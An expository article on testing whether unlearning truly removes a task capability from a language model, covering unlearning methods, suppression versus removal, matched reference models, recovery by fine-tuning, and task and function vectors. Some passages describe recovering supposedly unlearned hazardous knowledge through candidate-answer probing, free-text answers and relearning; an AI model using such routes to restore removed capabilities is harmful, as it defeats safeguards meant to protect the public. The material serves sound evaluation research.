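# Verifying that unlearning removes a task capability from a language model

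## What does it mean for a model to lose a capability?

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the effect of certain training data, a piece of knowledge, or an ability from a trained model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates the current interest to around 2016, when experts and policymakers began to treat unlearning as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Researchers who work on large language models have since turned to it to remove dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or computer attacks.

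It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model that no longer performs a task may have lost the means to perform it or may still have them, unused, in its weights.

### Inside a language model

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they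 vary with the prompt, while the weights set during training stay the same.

Each layer has two parts. One, a small feed-forward network, works on every position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions, and it does so through several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the match into a weight:

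$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which another matrix maps back into the residual stream. The queries and keys determine how much each position contributes to this average, and the values determine what it contributes. The weights at each position sum to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others.

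A model can pick up a task from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given the lines "sea → mer", "bread → pain" and "dog →", a capable model continues with "chien". Each completed pair is a demonstration, and "dog" is the test input. The information that the task is translation into French, and not into Spanish, has to reach the last token as activations, and only attention can carry it there from the earlier lines.

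To fine-tune a model, a developer picks a set of texts, measures how low a probability the model assigns to each correct next token (the loss), and repeatedly changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

### Three unlearning methods

Unlearning usually requires a forget set of text, whose effect on the model should be removed, and a retain set, whose effect should be kept. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as minimising $\ell_f + \lambda \ell_r$, where $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

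Gradient ascent increases the model's ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, so the model assigns that text less and less probability. The loss has no upper limit, and the updates do not weaken once a text has become improbable. Used alone, the method soon makes the model produce gibberish, a failure that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

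Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows the gradient ascent. It uses the ratio $r$ of the current model's probability of giving a forget-set answer to the original model's. NPO minimises the average of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a setting. This is equivalent to gradient ascent with each example's gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at one and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable.

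*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU's objective uses the model's activations, not its output probabilities. It pushes activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026).

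All three objectives are computed from the model's outputs or activations on a sample of text, and none includes a term for what the model could still produce under a different prompt or after a little more training.

### Data, facts and capabilities

Three different goals go by the name of unlearning, and a success at one can be a failure at another.

The oldest goal of unlearning is to delete the influence of particular data. In *Position*, a paper on how loosely the field uses the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term for this goal. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Because training involves chance, unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Approximate versions allow a small distance between the two distributions, sometimes with a formal guarantee.

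Under this definition, deleting training data correctly may or may not remove a capability that the data teaches. Suppose a publisher withdraws permission for a collection of French–English sentence pairs. A model retrained without the collection would probably still translate, because ordinary web text in the retained data teaches the same thing. Correct deletion would therefore preserve translation, and a model that lost it would differ from the retrained model and fail the test. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without authorisation. If the traces made the model better at mathematics in general, deletion has to remove that improvement too, and a model that merely declines to reproduce the traces has not unlearned them.

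Deleting a fact is different because the same fact may appear in thousands of documents, and nobody wants to delete them all. The difficulty is deciding which related facts the model should also forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The answer isn't in the training data, so somebody has to decide.

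Deleting a task capability means removing a model's ability to perform a kind of mapping or procedure on new inputs, such as translating into French or writing Perl programs that run. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may derive from unknown records, so there may be no list of records to delete. In practice, researchers collect texts that exhibit the capability and use them as the forget set, whether or not the model trained on them.

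Some authors doubt that this third goal is attainable. Bogen and colleagues argue that a developer can leave a document out of training but cannot single out a pattern that the model has learned across many documents. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that dangerous capabilities can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge, and concludes that unlearning is better suited to removing data than to controlling capabilities. Both objections are strongest when nobody knows which material teaches the capability. Translation into French is an easier case, because a developer could in principle filter the French out of the training data and observe how a model trained on the rest behaves.

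Yoon and colleagues would prefer other names for the second and third goals, such as editing or suppression. But the broad use of "unlearning" is now hard to avoid, and they accept it as a compromise if authors say each time which guarantee they claim.

### When does a model have a capability?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which belongs to the system, and performance, which also depends on circumstances. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The requirement about explanation excludes accidental successes,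 such as when a model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets 23 + 34 right without adding.

This account sets a demanding standard for unlearning. Because one favourable set of conditions is enough to show that a capability is present, showing that it is absent means ruling out every such set. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more statistical definition, counting a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline. This definition suits benchmarks better than claims of removal, because a prompt format that makes up one per cent of the test barely changes the average but may be all an attacker needs. The paper also usefully distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct changes to the activations can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training.

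### Suppression, removal and the matched reference

Suppression means that a model stops showing a capability but still has what it needs to perform it. Removal means that the model has lost what supported the capability, so it is no closer to having that capability than a model that never learned it.

Papers differ in how they use the words "removal" and "suppression". Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for training data and "suppression" for outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey, classifies methods by their intended effect and counts gradient ascent as removal because it changes the model's parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, counts most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression because adversarial prompts may still recover the knowledge. Since the same method can be classified either way, it is better to apply the two words to the resulting model than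 to the method. The second survey also describes an intermediate level, where the knowledge inside the model is weakened but not gone, and many real cases probably belong there.

To compare a model with "a model that never learned it", testers need a matched reference, which is a model that developers train in the same way but without the material to be forgotten. That material depends on the goal. For data deletion, the reference lacks only the named records. For capability deletion, it lacks everything that teaches the capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls this second kind of reference the oracle. In the French case, the data-deletion reference can still translate and the capability-deletion reference cannot, so a tester who uses the wrong one will reach an incorrect verdict.

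The right reference model may score above zero. A model that never learned French could still translate "table" and "information" correctly by copying the English word. If an unlearned model fails even on these words, it behaves differently from a model that never learned French, and a likely reason is that it refuses all translation requests.

The largest models usually have no matched reference because retraining them costs too much. Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget data. They ask researchers to state what the stand-in does and does not approximate.

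### A working criterion

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give a criterion that a tester can apply without settling what a capability ultimately is. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model and $\theta$ the edited one. The edit succeeds if

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta U(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon .$$

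In the first condition, $f$ ranges over question formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and yes-or-no, and $a$ ranges over recovery efforts within a budget $B$, such as fine-tuning on a limited number of examples. $M_f$ is the score on the target task, and "cast" means converting the weights to the numerical precision in which people will run the model. The best score over all combinations of format and recovery effort must stay below the threshold $\tau$. The second condition allows performance on everything worth keeping to fall by at most $\epsilon$. Without it, a developer could meet the first condition by ruining the whole model. For example, when Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl programming, they required the pass rates in Python and Bash to fall by less than 0.10 each.

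This criterion differs from the objectives that methods optimise because it takes a maximum. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) states a typical objective, which is to raise the loss on the forget examples as far as possible while the loss on retained data rises by no more than $\epsilon$. The damage limit is the same, but this objective measures forgetting only in the model as it stands, on one kind of example.

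The budget $B$ matters as much as the threshold $\tau$. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, so no edit to the weights makes recovery impossible. With a large enough $B$, even a model that had never seen French would fail the criterion. A sensible way to set $\tau$ is to apply the same recovery efforts to the matched reference, where one exists, and choose a value near the score it reaches. Fine-tuning also takes the criterion beyond Harding and Sharadin's account, which identifies a model by its architecture and parameters. On that account, a fine-tuned model is a different model, and its score shows how close the edited model was to having the capability.

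Nobody can test every format and every recovery effort, so the best score testers find is only a lower bound on the true maximum. One success is enough to refute a claim of removal, but the claim remains unproven however many attempts fail. Xu and colleagues handle this by having the evaluator declare the test conditions and thresholds beforehand, and by treating the claim as unsupported if a test is missing. They also want the conditions to hold at later dates, after the system has been updated.

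### A model that no longer translates into French

Suppose a developer applies one of the three methods to a model that translates English into French, and the model then fails every item on a translation test. Several different changes would produce this result. The model may have learned to refuse. It may no longer recognise the instruction "translate into French" but still translate when the prompt contains three demonstrations. It may be unable to write French but still pick the right translation from a list. It may have lost its general ability to write coherent text, including French, or it may have lost the translation capability itself.

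Experiments on other material show that most of these possibilities are real. Proud and Fram tested two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, that had been trained to refuse geography questions. Both refused all 159 held-out questions. Proud and Fram then had a smaller model propose candidate answers and asked the two copies whether each was correct. When the true answer was among the candidates, the copies favoured it 90.8% of the time on average, against 96.2% for the untouched model. The copies had clearly not lost the facts, although an attacker would have gained little from this method, since the smaller model's own majority answer was slightly more accurate over all 159 facts.

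Fan and colleagues describe a case in which two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, produced the same wrong answer in different ways. On a multiple-choice question about virus synthesis, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly chose B, but the versions unlearned with each method chose D. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options together, while RMU had kept the scores closer to the original pattern but changed their order. When the models answered the whole test in free text, 16% of the RMU model's answers still implied the correct option, compared with 2% for NPO and 70% for the original. NPO's figure is low partly because the method damaged the model's writing, so it does not necessarily mean that NPO worked better.

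The closest real experiment to the French example is one by Lee and colleagues on Korean. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, and a model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model was now nearly indistinguishable from one that had never learned Korean. They also trained a model with random initial weights to match the oracle in the same way.

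Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the best result for each. The student that had once been bilingual relearned Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. Before this retraining, the two students had given nearly the same outputs, so the difference lay in their weights, and testing their answers on that text would not have revealed it. The models were very small and Korean made up half of the original training data, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. The same pattern appeared in a second set of models, where the capability to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

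## What is a task vector, and does it stand for a capability?

In the Korean experiment, two models gave nearly the same outputs and differed only in their weights, so a tester has good reason to examine a model's internals as well as its answers. One place to look is the task vector, a single vector of activations that researchers can isolate and that represents which task the prompt calls for. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without demonstrations often makes the model perform the task. If the vector stood for the capability itself, a tester could verify removal by checking that the vector was gone.

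### Two objects with one name

Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" for a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, later used the term for activations. A task vector in the first sense has as many entries as the model has weights, and it is the same for every prompt. A task vector in the second sense has only as many entries as the residual stream at one token, and the model computes a new one for each prompt.

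Weight-difference vectors are also an unlearning tool. In the simplest version, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model $\theta_0$ on the forget set, obtains weights $\theta_F$, and subtracts a multiple of the difference from the original:

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_F - \theta_0)$$

If moving a model's weights in one direction improves it at a task, moving them in the opposite direction should make it worse at that task. *SoK* lists subtracting a task vector in this way among the methods intended for removal, although the subtraction guarantees only that the weights have changed.

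Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, address the harder case in which a model learned the forget and retain material together. Let $\tau_m$ be the total change in one layer's weights during training. They look for the part $\tau_F$ that minimises

$$\|(\tau_m - \tau_F)P_F\|^2 + \lambda\|\tau_F P_R\|^2 + \gamma\|\tau_F\|^2$$

and subtract a multiple of it. Here $P_F$ and $P_R$ project onto the main directions of the layer's inputs on forget and retain data. The first term is small when the change left behind has little effect on forget inputs, the second when the subtraction has little effect on retain inputs, and the third when the subtraction itself is small. Most of their experiments use image classifiers, with a preliminary one on a three-billion-parameter language model. The method fails when the two kinds of input share the same directions, as happens with randomly chosen individual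 records. French translation might be difficult for the same reason if the model must keep translating the same English words into Spanish.

From here on, "task vector" means the activation.

### Extracting a task vector

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →". They copied the residual stream at the last arrow after an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on "corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the copy. The copied vector held no information about corn because the first prompt ended with a dummy input, "plum". Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

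In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for a different task from the one demonstrated in the prompt. The demonstrations changed verbs to the past tense, which the model did correctly 96% of the time without an inserted vector. When they inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced that form 95% of the time, even though the prompt still contained the past-tense demonstrations. With two other pairs of tasks, the model did the inserted task correctly 77% and 78% of the time.

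A residual stream holds everything the model has computed at that position, much of which may be unrelated to the task. Todd, Li and colleagues therefore looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the last token in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a set of correct demonstrations, the effect is a higher probability for the right answer, and the intermediate step is the output of one head.

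The procedure begins with a set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$ that the model answers correctly. For each head $h$, Todd and colleagues average its output $a_h(p)$ at the last token:

$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that "sea" might appear with the French word for "bread". The shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ keeps the format but no longer shows a consistent task, and the model gives the right answer $y$ a lower probability. Next they run the model on $\tilde p$ again, with the output of head $h$ replaced by its average from the good prompts. The rise in the probability of $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

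$$\mathrm{CIE}(h \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$. Averaging this effect over all tasks and shuffled prompts gives each head a score, and the highest-scoring heads form a set $\mathcal{A}$. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448 heads. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads:

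$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

To test it, they add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations, about a third of the way through the layers. Injection accuracy is the share of test inputs $x_i$ that the model then answers correctly:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(v,\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i; v, \ell) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y(x_i; v, \ell)$ is the model's answer when $v$ is injected after layer $\ell$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Injection accuracy can also be used to compare vectors. For example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) rebuilds function vectors from the contributions of individual demonstrations and reports the rebuilt vector's injection accuracy relative to the original's.

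The function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and English–French translation, from 5.5% to 57.5%, and raised that of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only test inputs that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of the model's in-context performance the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

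The head scores have two weaknesses. They are measured by replacing one head at a time, which misses heads that matter only in combination. They are also averaged over all tasks, so every task gets the same set of heads, and a head that is crucial for only one task may be left out.

### Tasks that one vector cannot restore

On many tasks, demonstrations restore performance but injecting a task vector does not, which is evidence against the vector standing for a capability. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks built from a public collection of instructions, using another language model to grade the answers. The vectors worked well for translating a sentence into French or rewriting one as a command. They failed at sorting "banana, pen, shark" by type, which the model did correctly when it saw demonstrations. Answers consistently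 received higher grades for being the right kind of answer than for being correct.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks use several vectors, and tested this on 100 car descriptions that the model had to convert into a structured record of colour, city and model. A single vector from the end of the prompt made almost no difference; the average probability of the correct colour was 0.02 with or without it. When they used a separate vector for each part of the record, copied from the matching position in the last demonstration, that probability rose to 0.61, and the probability of the correct city rose from 0.55 to 0.93. In one case the vector came from just before the word "green" in the demonstration, but the model wrote "red", the colour of the new car. The vector evidently carried the instruction to fill in a colour, and the model took the colour itself from the new description.

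*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit for tasks whose output depends closely on the whole input. The table gives the paper's percentage accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Translation | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight demonstrations | 71.1 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 80.1 |
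| No demonstrations | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues' method) | 53.1 | 88.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 41.3 |
| Function vector | 64.1 | 50.8 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 41.7 |
| Task operator | 71.9 | 100.0 | 51.6 | 28.1 | 75.8 |

The failure depends on the model as well as the task. On Qwen3-8B, a function vector reached 57.0% on Deduplicate, against 76.6% with demonstrations.

The task operator in the last row is Xiong and colleagues' alternative to a fixed vector. They start from an exact identity for the output $u$ of one attention head:

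$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it did not attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention on other tokens, and $b$ is what the demonstrations add to its output. The operator stores average values of $w$ and $b$ for every head. Because it multiplies $u'$, its effect changes with the test input, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount to every input. The operator also acts on the tokens of the input and of the answer. When Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed parts of the prompt in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on Reverse fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. The last token of the prompt therefore lacks part of what the demonstrations contribute to this task.

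### A single distilled demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for such limits. They conjecture that a task vector encodes one demonstration distilled from those in the prompt. They analyse a simplified transformer whose attention omits the exponential weighting. Given demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, this model can predict by multiplying the test input by a matrix proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. An injected task vector supplies only one blended pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$, so the sum reduces to the rank-one matrix $\bar y \bar x^\top$ and every output is a multiple of $\bar y$.

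A rank-one matrix $W$ can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$, so that $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. All outputs of $W$ lie along one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by combining tasks with their inverses. The vector for turning lower case into upper case scored 0.91, and the vector for the reverse scored 0.99. In the combined task, where the model must switch the case of each letter, it scored perfectly with ten demonstrations but only 0.55 with the vector. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The two exceptions were copying, at 0.98, and antonyms, at 0.73. These fit the theory if reversing the sign of a word's vector roughly gives its antonym. The translation results are weaker evidence, because even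 with demonstrations the model scored only 0.54 when English and French inputs were mixed.

Taken literally, however, the theory also rules out a task that the vector can do. A rank-one matrix could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because these outputs do not lie on one line. A real model must be adding something that the simplified one lacks, most plausibly what it already knows about letters. The distilled demonstration also differs from an ordinary one. In Llama-13B, a task vector gave 73.5% on translation tasks, compared with 57.8% for one real demonstration.

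The model's perfect score with demonstrations on the change-of-case task shows that it had the capability, but injecting a single vector did not bring it out. Low injection accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent.

### The same task in another prompt

A user can also request a task with an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used unrelated text and instructions for other tasks as the uninformative prompts, instead of shuffled demonstrations. Across about 50 tasks, they selected the 20 most influential heads for demonstrations and the 20 for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

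Adding both vectors together usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding one of them twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also note that a common representation may exist in a form their method does not detect.

A function vector can also depend on the format of the prompts it is extracted from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal.

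An unlearned model may therefore still form a task vector from demonstrations even if it no longer forms one after an instruction, so a missing vector is evidence only about the kind of prompt tested.

### Learned vectors

Extraction can also miss the best vector a model could use. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained the vector directly. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector $v$ by gradient descent to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, v)$, the loss on correct answers to prompts without demonstrations. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, learned vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven datasets. Vectors extracted by Hendel and colleagues' method averaged 37.8%, function vectors 37.3%, and ordinary prompts with eight demonstrations slightly under 80%. At the fourth token of the prompt, learned vectors still scored 78.4%, while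 both kinds of extracted vector scored below 3%.

The weights were the same in all these tests, so the model could do much more than the extracted vectors had indicated. But a learned vector is harder to interpret because its training uses correct answers. If a learned vector restored a capability in an unlearned model, the capability might have survived unlearning, or the vector's training might have built it from related skills. Training a vector the same way on a matched reference model would help distinguish these explanations.

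### What the vector carries

A function vector for the capitals task is the same whether the test input is France or Egypt, so it cannot supply "Paris" in one case and "Cairo" in the other. That difference has to come from the test input and the weights that process it. Todd and colleagues accordingly describe a function vector as a trigger for a procedure the model already has. Their vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, as one would expect if the layers after that point have to carry out the procedure. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that attention heads in later layers convert learned vectors into changes in the output. When they disabled the heads that used the vector most, accuracy dropped sharply.

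Han and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe the same division as encoding and decoding. A model encodes which task the prompt calls for, then applies a procedure that depends on that encoding. They found that the quality of the encoding predicts how well a model performs in context. Encoding quality is therefore useful to measure, but good performance requires both parts, and unlearning could damage either one.

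A model can also perform a task without a clear vector for it. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear function from examples. Task vectors emerged but were often weak, and in deeper models the information about the task appeared to spread across layers. The researchers suggest that deeper models can compute the answer more directly and rely less on a stored summary of the task.

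A task vector thus identifies the task, and sometimes the kind of answer expected, but it does not contain the knowledge and computation needed to perform it. In the French example, the unlearned model might still form a normal translation vector after losing the vocabulary, or it might keep the vocabulary but no longer form the vector. If adding a fixed vector from the original model made the unlearned model translate new words correctly, the vocabulary must have survived. If the vector had no effect, the vocabulary might be gone, or unlearning might have changed the later layers so they no longer respond to the old vector.

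## Can a task vector be split into contributions from single examples?

A prompt usually contains several demonstrations but yields a single function vector. For simple word-mapping tasks, this vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors that each come from one demonstration. Most of this similarity comes from a direction that all demonstrations of the task share, so the sum is much less informative about what any one demonstration adds.

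### Isolating one demonstration

For any single prompt, an exact split follows from the way attention works. A head's output at the last token is a weighted average of values, so it divides into one term for each demonstration and one for the rest of the prompt:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in E_i} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in Q} a_j v_j$$

Here $E_i$ contains the tokens of demonstration $i$, and $Q$ contains the test input and the last token. This identity holds for every head on every prompt, so it is not evidence that demonstrations act independently. Because the attention weights sum to one, changing the second demonstration can alter the weights on all the others. Earlier layers may also have moved information from the first two demonstrations into the values at the third. This flow of information is called contextualization.

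A harder test is to predict the full vector from what the last token reads when it can attend to only one demonstration at a time. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports this test on six open models, three from the Gemma 2 family (2 to 27 billion parameters) and three from the Llama family (1 to 8 billion). Each prompt contains three, five or ten demonstrations of one of ten tasks. Five tasks are plain mappings, such as country to capital, present to past tense, or English to French. In the other five, some demonstrations fit more than one rule. For example, "menu → menu" fits both translating into French and copying the word.

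The researchers compute a separate function vector for each prompt, rather than averaging over prompts as Todd and colleagues did. Each vector is the sum of the outputs of 20 to 70 attention heads, depending on the model. To get the example vector $v_i$, they block the last token's attention to everything except demonstration $i$ and the test input, then sum the outputs of the same heads.

In the intact model, this isolates a demonstration only at the final step. The third demonstration can still attend to the first two, so its example vector may contain information from them. The researchers therefore repeat the experiment with attention between demonstrations also blocked.

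### One set of weights for all prompts

The next step is to find weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that rebuild the full vector from the example vectors. The researchers fit one set of weights to a whole batch of $B$ prompts:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{b=1}^{B} \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i^{(b)} - v^{(b)} \Big\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Here $v^{(b)}$ is the full function vector of prompt $b$, and the last term discourages large weights. Separate weights for each prompt would make the fit easier, because they could match that prompt's attention pattern. With shared weights, the same five weights must fit all 2,304 entries of the function vector in every five-demonstration prompt given to gemma-2-2b, the smallest Gemma model.

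Cosine and R-squared measure how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. R-squared is the share of the variation in the original vector that the rebuilt one accounts for. On gemma-2-2b, the mean cosine was at least 0.925 (an angle of about 22 degrees) and the mean R-squared was at least 0.875, both in the intact model and with attention between demonstrations blocked.

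According to the researchers' slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, the rebuilt vectors also recovered at least 97% of the original vectors' injection accuracy. This comparison uses each vector's best layer and multiplier, so it tests the vectors' direction much more than their length.

### Example vectors from the wrong prompts

The researchers ran two control tests to check whether the good fit had a trivial cause. In the first, they applied the same random shuffle and sign flips to the entries of every example vector. This preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but destroys their relation to the full vector. The cosine fell to nearly zero, and R-squared to around zero or below. The good fit therefore depends on the directions of the example vectors, not only on their lengths and the angles between them.

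The second test was to rebuild each prompt's function vector from the example vectors of other prompts for the same task. For instance, the function vector of a prompt about France and Japan might be rebuilt from the example vectors of a prompt about Peru and Kenya. The fit was worse but still good, with a cosine often around 0.80 to 0.85 and an R-squared often around 0.70 to 0.80.

A simple model shows what this means. Suppose each example vector is the sum of a part $m$ that is the same for the whole task and a part $e_i$ that is specific to the demonstration. The rebuilt vector is then

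$$\sum_i w_i v_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) m + \sum_i w_i e_i .$$

Example vectors from the wrong prompts supply the first term, the shared part, as well as those from the right prompts do, but they fail on the second. If the wrong ones reach an R-squared of 0.70 to 0.80 and the right ones reach 0.875, the correct pairing adds between 0.075 and 0.175, or roughly 40 to 60% of what the shared part leaves unexplained. Individual demonstrations therefore do contribute, but much less than a reader would infer from the 0.875 alone.

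Injection accuracy cannot separate the part of a task vector that is specific to one prompt from the part shared across prompts, because a vector can work well without the prompt-specific part. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the mean of task vectors from many prompts consistently gave higher accuracy than vectors from single prompts. A rebuilt vector could therefore match the original's accuracy even if the split between demonstrations were wrong.

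### Reading the weights

The table shows some of the published weights for prompts with five demonstrations on gemma-2-2b. "Blocked" means that demonstrations could not attend to one another. In the ambiguous past-tense task, the second and fourth demonstrations are clear cases such as "make → made", while the others are pairs such as "let → let".

| Task | Attention between demonstrations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Sum |
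|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | Blocked | 0.157 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.312 | 1.13 |
| Country–capital | Intact | 0.173 | 0.359 | 0.227 | 0.187 | 0.184 | 1.13 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Blocked | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.315 | 0.350 | 1.14 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Intact | 0.209 | 0.395 | 0.066 | 0.497 | −0.011 | 1.16 |

Take a prompt that gives the capitals of France, Japan, Egypt, Peru and Kenya, in that order. In the intact model, the fit approximates its function vector as

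$$v \approx 0.173\,v_1 + 0.359\,v_2 + 0.227\,v_3 + 0.187\,v_4 + 0.184\,v_5 .$$

The paper labels the weights as normalised, but they sum to 1.13, so they must be divided by that sum to give shares. The second demonstration, "Japan → Tokyo", then has a 32% share. When attention between demonstrations is blocked, its share is 17%, and the last demonstration has the largest share, at 28%.

The weights depend only on position, so any country that came second would get the same 0.359. None of this shows that Japan matters more than France. Anything specific to Japan can enter only through $v_2$.

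The weights also determine how much the individual parts shrink. In the simple model above, the rebuilt vector contains 1.13 times the shared part $m$. If the five individual parts have equal length and unrelated directions, their weighted sum is $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 0.53$ times as long as one of them. Relative to the shared part, this sum is less than half as large as the individual part of a single example vector.

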